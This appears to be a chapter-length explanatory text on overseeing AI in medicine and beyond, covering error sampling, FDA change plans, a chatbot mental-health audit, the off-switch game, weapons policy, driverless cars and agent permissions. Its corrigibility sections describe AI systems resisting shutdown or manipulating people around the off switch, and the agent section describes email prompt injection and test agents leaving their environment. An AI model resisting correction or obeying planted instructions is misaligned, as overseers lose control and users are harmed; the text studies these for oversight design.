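At five minutes a case, checking 1,600 cases a month takes 133 hours, compared with 33 hours for 400. Lowering the alarm limit requires less checking. If 14 errors in 400 cases trigger the alarm, the average wait falls to 1.4 months, which avoids about 75 errors. False alarms would then occur about every two and a half years instead of every 25, which most hospitals should be willing to accept.

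The calculation assumes that the doctor notices every error. If she notices only half, and the hospital sets its three-standard-deviation limit to match, the average wait with 400 cases rises from 2.3 to 3.5 months. The calculation also assumes that she can tell immediately whether the software was wrong, but in breast screening a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

A monthly count also resets each month, so several slightly bad months in a row may never trigger an alarm. A cumulative sum chart avoids this by keeping a running total. In this example, each error adds 34 points and each correct case subtracts 1, but the total never goes below zero. At a 2% error rate, 100 cases add 68 points and subtract 98, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 4%, they add 136 and subtract 96, so the total climbs until it passes the alarm limit.

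No chart can make up for a very small sample. If Utah's prescription pilot continues at the same pace through September, physicians checking a sample of renewals in its last phase will see at most about seven a month. Even at a 4% error rate, they would come across an error only about once every four months.

### Incident reports and retesting

Sampling mostly finds the kinds of error the hospital has told its reviewers to look for. Reports from staff and patients can reveal others, such as a booking system sending a patient the alarming reason for her test. But these reports can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. A fall in reports may mean the system has improved or staff have given up reporting. A useful report should record the software version, what information the system had, what it did and how someone caught the problem.

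The hospital should also retest the system after every update by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If accuracy on 1,000 cases rises from 95% to 96%, the new version may have corrected 30 old errors and introduced 20 new ones. The net gain of ten could easily be chance, while the 20 new errors are in cases where doctors have learned to trust the software. Somebody should read those 20 cases before the new version reaches patients. The hospital should regularly add recent patients' cases to the test set, and keep the set private so that the developer can't tune the system to pass.

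Retesting requires knowing that an update has happened. A contract for a product based on a language model should therefore fix the version and require notice before the supplier changes it.

### What a change control plan covers

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs the FDA's authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law created an exception for manufacturers that submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Healthcare Dive, the agency has authorised such plans through all three of its main approval routes for devices.

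A plan has three parts. Software that reads eye photographs gives a simple, invented example.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Accept photographs from a second brand of camera |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, with a pass mark | At least 85% sensitivity in 500 patients photographed with the new camera |
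| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | More clinics can offer the test, but the new camera's colours may mislead the software |

The December 2024 text of the FDA guidance allows for both automatic updates and changes that people make. It recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all of which must stay within the device's intended use. Retraining on more data of the same kind fits these limits well, but replacing the underlying language model probably does not, because the new model may differ in ways the manufacturer did not list. The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A manufacturer that departs from its plan may lose the right to sell the device.

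A change control plan covers the manufacturer's changes to the device, but not changes in the setting where it is used. When the share of patients with a sepsis alert more than doubled because the patients had changed, such a plan would not have required anyone to respond. The protocol should include plans for monitoring in real use only "as applicable". The manufacturer tests each change itself, and the FDA does not intend to review changes again if they followed the plan, so a hospital can't assume that anyone outside the company has examined the version it is using. The hospital can at least find out what changed, because the FDA recommends that the labelling describe each change and the device's current performance.

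### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A chatbot's agreement can do harm even if no single reply looks wrong. For example, it can strengthen a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him, much as repeated reassurance can keep an anxious man away from parties. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. The chatbot's supportive replies reinforce the psychological process that is making the person ill, and each round makes the next one worse.

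They tested for such loops by having a language model play the user. They created 30 characters by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement, reassurance, closeness or permission to do something risky. Each character had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Other models scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

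Scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for characters with mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some gradually worsened, some went wrong almost immediately and some recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The companies have since released newer models.

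Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation with a safer one, then let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version. The improvement lasted but was small, so correcting a single reply may not be enough to make the rest of a conversation safe.

The results don't show how often chatbots harm real people. The model playing the user was instructed to provoke unsafe behaviour, so part of the rise in scores may reflect growing pressure from the user. Ten exchanges are also very different from months of daily use. When the researchers compared the automated scores with ratings by 27 doctors, the scores agreed with a doctor's ratings about as well as two doctors agreed with each other (correlations of 0.49 and 0.41). But neither correlation is high, and none of the ten doctors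 who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, whose chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that filters on single responses largely miss this kind of harm. In their own data, however, the model that scored each exchange separately produced averages that closely matched the scores for whole conversations, with a correlation of 0.87. Checking individual exchanges may therefore work if the check looks for subtle problems, such as feeding a false belief, and somebody tracks the scores over time. Filters that look only for obvious danger, and tests that stop after one reply, would still miss most of the harm.

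Signs of a problem may appear in the user's behaviour over several weeks. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her partner is about to leave her twice in the first week, then five, nine and 14 times in the following weeks. Every answer may be sensible, but she is becoming dependent on the reassurance. A health service could track these counts and have a clinician contact her if they keep rising. This would mean storing and analysing very private conversations, so she should agree to it beforehand and know who will see the results.

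Nobody knows how common these harms are. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), named after the psychiatric term for a shared delusion, warns of a "single-person echo chamber" in which a chatbot returns a user's own interpretations in a distorted and more persuasive form. It also acknowledges that much of its account is speculative. Health services therefore have reason to collect data on long-term use before they offer such chatbots to large numbers of vulnerable patients.

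### The off-switch game

Monitoring only helps if people can act on what they find. A system that pursues a goal may have a reason to stop them, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) argues that the system's uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

In their game, a system can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The system aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. Suppose it calculates a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Its options are worth:

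- acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting a perfect judge decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. Such a person stops the action exactly when it would do harm, so her decision gives the system information it lacks.

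Real people make mistakes. If the judge errs at rate *e*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2, the value of acting immediately, only if *e* is below 0.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original results to any pattern of human error.

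The limit falls as the system becomes more confident.

| System's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the judge's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the stakes are equal, the system has a reason to defer only if the person's error rate is lower than the system's estimate of its own. Refusing to defer can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer her an off switch, and a ventilator should not obey a delirious patient. But the same reasoning lets an overconfident system ignore a competent doctor. Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

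### When the system has the wrong idea of the goal

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a system that correctly infers those preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. As it learns, the system comes to obey only the orders that are best for them.

This depends on the system accounting for everything people care about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, systems that left something out obeyed too little and could do worse than fully obedient ones. For example, a dosing system might consider a patient's glucose but not her fear of passing out at work, and so treat her repeated requests for less insulin as mistakes. Milli and colleagues suggest starting with a period of full obedience, during which the system compares a person's orders with what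 its model would have recommended. If the model often can't explain even a first order, it is probably missing something, and the system should keep obeying.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes a stronger objection. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals by working with her. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's goal, and half the time that error makes the system count a loss of 50 points as a gain. The resulting 5% chance of losing 50 points is an average loss of 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the person could gain at best. An off switch doesn't help if the faulty system decides whether to obey it, because the system calculates that continuing is good for her.

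The result improves if engineers build the system so that it has to obey a shutdown command. The person can then use a cautious strategy that earns 1 point when the system works and nothing when it is faulty, or 0.9 points on average. But if the system can avoid the switch, the expected loss returns. The shutdown still has an important advantage over deference because it depends on one small piece of software that engineers can check, rather than on the system's entire account of what people value.

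The argument from uncertainty is also sensitive to other assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that small changes can remove the system's incentive to defer to a person if they interact more than once, the person is not fully rational, or asking her has a downside. All three conditions are normal in a hospital.

### Building in correctability

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted systems to accept correction even when their goals are wrong. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or switch it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and keeps itself and any systems it creates open to correction. They thought uncertainty about goals was not enough to make a system corrigible. For example, a system designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction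 might be unsure which drugs satisfy people most but still resist attempts to stop it from drugging them.

Rewarding the system for shutting down when somebody presses the button can give it a reason to influence whether they press it, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose a system expects 10 points from finishing its task. A 3-point reward for shutting down gives it a reason to keep people away from the button, while a 20-point reward gives it a reason to make them press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. At exactly 10 points it is indifferent, but Carey shows that even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing the button's parts for something else, can then determine what it does.

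Soares and colleagues left the problem open, and according to *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm had yet given systems a reason to accept correction across a plausible range of simple examples. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has since offered a formal solution for the off-switch game. It ranks deferring to people and preserving their access to the switch strictly above the task, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disabling the switch. The proof applies to systems that have these priorities, but nobody can yet confirm that a trained language model does.

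A hospital should put the means of stopping a system outside the system's control. For example, an agent that follows up blood tests can't book anything once the clinic cancels its login, whatever its goals are. This works only if the agent can't restore the login, use somebody else's or pass its work to another agent that still has access.

### Stopping a system in a clinic

Someone on every shift needs the authority to stop the system without asking a manager first. A nurse who sees three strange doses at two in the morning should be able to stop the dosing software, and the hospital should not punish her if the doses turn out to be correct. Restarting the software should require more people, including someone who has found out what went wrong. The alarm limits should have fixed consequences. For example, 14 errors in a month could start an investigation, and 17 could bring back advance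 review of every case.

The hospital can stop the system for one patient or one type of decision without switching it off entirely, or return to the previous version if it has kept a copy that still works with its other software. It also has to deal with unfinished work. If the blood test agent stops while 40 patients are waiting for repeat tests, staff need a list of those patients so that they can book the tests themselves.

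The fallback has to handle the work. If a breast screening service had cut readings by as much as the Swedish trial did, it would need about 79% more readings once it stopped using the software. If it had also reduced its staff to match the lower number, it would have to delay women's appointments or have only one radiologist read each image. The service should decide in advance which it would do, and for how long.

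Staff also have to remember how to do the work. The regular sessions without AI that keep doctors in practice can test this too, if the hospital records the doctors' accuracy and how many cases they complete. If the doctors can't keep up safely, the hospital should hire or train more people, or give the system less to do.

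## Applying the requirements outside medicine

Medicine has five features that make it easier for a hospital to hand decisions to an AI safely. Doctors and nurses are licensed professionals, so they already have duties to the patient and can lose the right to practise. A mandate can name the patient, who can usually explain what she wants. Eventually, her health normally shows whether a decision was right. The hospital can compare the AI with clinicians who do the same work. Somebody usually has time to step in if the AI makes a mistake. Weapons, driverless taxis and software agents each lack some of these features.

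| Feature | Weapons | Driverless taxis | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed profession | No, but soldiers answer to a chain of command | Drivers need a licence, but nobody is driving | Rarely |
| Identifiable person to serve | The commander, but not the people at risk | The passenger, but not other road users | The user, but not the people the agent deals with |
| Measurable outcomes | Often unknown after an attack | Crashes and injuries | For some tasks |
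| Human standard of comparison | Poor | Good | For some tasks |
| Time to intervene | Sometimes none | Seconds | Until the agent does something irreversible |

### Human judgment over weapons

The United Nations (UN) defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). American policy allows them under conditions set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has to approve each target. A ship's officer could switch on a system that shoots down incoming missiles and then only watch it, because the missiles may arrive faster than she could approve each shot. Yampolskiy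 similarly told Conn that he thought people were too slow to meaningfully control military drones and automated trading.

Much of the directive resembles a mandate. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. If the algorithm, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. But the directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against objects such as missiles, and it does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

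Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. A defender could reply that no single level suits both a missile defense system and a drone that targets people. That is a good reason to set the level separately for each weapon, which officials could do in the senior reviews. But the reviews take place inside the department, so outsiders have little chance to check what level the officials accepted.

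As with the 90% vote at Asilomar, governments at the UN have agreed on wording without agreeing on what it requires. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The later version refers to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair's statement to a United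 Nations committee.

JURIST reports that when the treaty's members met in November, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented them from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, since all 128 members must agree. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support binding rules or are open to negotiating them.

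Limits on time, place and type of target carry over from medicine to weapons, and so does the need for new approval after a change. The requirement to ask the affected person what she values doesn't carry over, because nobody asks a target for consent and civilians nearby have no say. The laws of war have to take the place of consent by requiring attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

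Test results are also less informative, because an enemy will look for whatever the tests missed. Hundreds of trials without a mistake are evidence only about the tactics used in those trials. An enemy who finds one way to make an ambulance look like a tank can repeat it. The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", but these help only to the extent that the testers match the enemy's inventiveness.

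Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The American directive is much less restrictive, but it exempts supervised and non-lethal autonomous weapons only if they target objects. Both the proposed ban and the directive are stricter about weapons that target people, and a limit based on the type of target would be easier to check than one based on "appropriate" judgment.

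### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon is about who may set such limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*), ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

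Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and lost 2–1 on 25 September. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding the kind of security risk the procurement law covers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

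The Pentagon accepted the law as a limit but wanted to decide on any narrower limits itself, while Anthropic wanted two further limits in the contract. The Pentagon can argue that voters choose the government, not Anthropic, and that an army can't depend on a supplier that might withdraw during a war. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, accordingly orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The memorandum also orders them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people see this order as a response to the dispute.

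The second argument is strongest against a supplier with a remote off switch. No hospital would buy a ventilator that its maker could turn off during an operation. A restriction that both sides know about when they sign a contract is different, because the buyer can choose another supplier. But switching takes time once a model is part of many other systems, and the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days to remove this one.

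Anthropic argues that a developer knows its model's weaknesses and should be able to refuse uses for which the model is not reliable enough. Medicine divides this authority among the manufacturer, who states what a device is for, a regulator, who checks the evidence for that use, and the doctor, who may sometimes depart from it on her own responsibility. The Pentagon both buys the AI and wrote the main policy on autonomous weapons. As Nguyen and Horowitz point out, the June memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for AI. The supplier's contract is therefore one of the few outside limits, and a weak one, because another supplier may accept the work without such limits.

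Legislation would give the limits a firmer basis. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued in February that safety and basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would stop the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the vaguest phrase in the directive. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve.

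The June memorandum also ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. It calls for systems that are "steerable", meaning that people can shape their behaviour to pursue given objectives, and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them. These resemble the two Asilomar requirements, but the objectives are the government's, not necessarily those of everyone the system affects.

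### Cars with nobody driving

Legislators have gone further in assigning responsibility for driverless cars than for medical AI. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not count a car as self-driving if somebody has to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately. That rules out the arrangement John Havens feared, in which people become inattentive because a system nearly always works. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives.

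Under the Act, a person in the car who could take over is the user-in-charge. She can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, though she must still, for example, insure it. The car can signal her to take over, but it must give her enough time, and she becomes responsible for the driving only when that time runs out. If the car carries only passengers, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. The Act therefore avoids making the person in the front seat a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for failures she had little control over. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

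In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 closed this gap by letting officers send the manufacturer a notice of the violation. The notice isn't a fine, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend a company's permit. It suspended Cruise's in 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street and the department found that Cruise had not been open about what happened. Suspension is a blunt penalty, but unlike a penalty on a single human driver, it stops a whole fleet at once.

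Remote staff have limited control over driverless cars. At Waymo, the largest American operator, they normally do not steer. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it sends them a question with the car's camera images. They suggest an answer, and the software decides whether the car can safely follow it. The car has to brake by itself for a child who runs into the road, because a delay in the connection would make it dangerous to rely on remote staff.

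This is deferral, which works only if requests arrive at different times. If 800 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 13 people can keep up when the requests are evenly spread. If every car suddenly asks ten questions an hour, the company needs about 133. Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked for confirmation first, and a backlog of requests left cars standing in the road. A hospital whose AI passes unusual cases to one on-call doctor has the same weakness, for example during an epidemic.

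Crash statistics give driverless cars better safety evidence than most medical AI has. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They estimated the human rates from police crash records and mileage data, adjusting for where Waymo drives and for unreported injuries. They counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's crashes with a suspected serious injury or death were 85% less frequent, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 99%, and its injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent. Waymo later put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90% over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

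Waymo's employees did the analysis, but the police records are open to other researchers, and the gap is too large for the adjustments to explain easily. The choice of human standard matters more. The benchmark is the average driver, including drunk and exhausted ones, while the British Act requires a standard at least as high as that of a careful and competent driver. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average, a car that crashes 80% less than average would crash 60% less than they do. The maker of a car that crashes only 30% less than average could still advertise it as safer than human drivers, although it would crash 40% more than a careful driver.

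Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2016. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Each death, including one caused by another driver, increases that distance.

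Cars with a good crash record can also repeatedly do something dangerous. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Some of the incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Cameras on the buses let the district detect the violations without waiting for an injury. Staged release, incident reports and retesting therefore work well for vehicles too. But pedestrians can't refuse to share the road with the cars, so a public safety standard has to protect them in place of consent.

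### How people widen an agent's permissions

An ordinary user often writes a software agent's mandate by clicking "allow". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer programs. By default, the user must approve each action, but she can let the agent proceed without approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%.

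Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, up from about 5%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Many had probably stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. Nobody set a standard the agent had to meet before this change, though it otherwise resembles a sensible staged release. Even 750 sessions without a serious mistake would show only that such mistakes occur in fewer than one session in 250, assuming the user would notice them. The model may also have changed several times during those sessions.

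The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, based on a comparison with an estimate from the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This comparison needs care because METR's estimate is for a success rate of only 50%, and a user who wants her program to work the first time has good reason to give the agent less freedom than that.

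Programmers can also run tests, compare versions and undo most changes. A personal agent with access to its user's email and payment accounts has fewer such safeguards. Suppose a woman asks one to organise her mother's birthday, with a budget of £100. The budget is a good hard limit because software can count money. She can also return the wrong present. Email has no equivalent limit, because one tactless message to her sister could do more harm than 50 invitations. She could let the agent write freely to restaurants and shops, and approve any message to a person herself.

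The people who receive the messages are not parties to her mandate, and some may try to exploit it. An email can contain hidden instructions, such as an order to forward her bank statements, and an agent that reads the email may obey them. This is again the problem of the adaptive enemy, which few medical systems have had to face. Firm restrictions on what the agent can reach are a better defence than its judgment, but only if the agent cannot get around them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment.

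Shops and banks also need to know whether an agent has permission to act. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes a digital permission that would let them check, because the owner issues it to one agent and no other agent can use it. In the paper's example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000. A bank could check that limit and trace the order to her, but the permission can't show that the agent understood what she wanted.

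### When one agent delegates to another

Agents can also delegate work to other agents. The birthday agent might use a second agent to find a restaurant and a third to buy the present. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task, whether the parties are people or machines. A mandate that names only the first agent leaves the others without clear limits.

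One proposal is that an agent should pass on only the permissions that each part of the task requires. This rule directly applies the medical requirement of narrow scope, but it needs an addition for anything that agents can use up, such as money. If an agent has £100 and gives two other agents a limit of £100 each, neither can spend more than the first agent could, but together they can spend £200. The first agent has to divide the budget between them, or all three have to draw on one shared account.

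Instructions can also change as they pass along the chain. If each handover preserves the user's meaning 95% of the time and the errors are independent, five handovers preserve it 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>). If a check at every handover catches and corrects four errors in five, the figure rises to 95% (0.99<sup>5</sup>). Checks by copies of the same model may catch far fewer errors, since the copies are likely to misread an instruction in the same way.

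Human review is the first requirement to fail here, because a person can't read every message between dozens of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest setting fixed points in a long chain of agents where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. An agent has no savings or licence to lose, so its owner or developer would have to accept the liability. The option to stop is more immediately useful, because a user could require it before payments, messages to strangers and anything else she can't undo.

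Taking back a delegated decision is also harder in a chain of agents. If the woman cancels the party, withdrawing the first agent's permission must also cancel every permission that came from it. Otherwise the restaurant agent may still pay the deposit.
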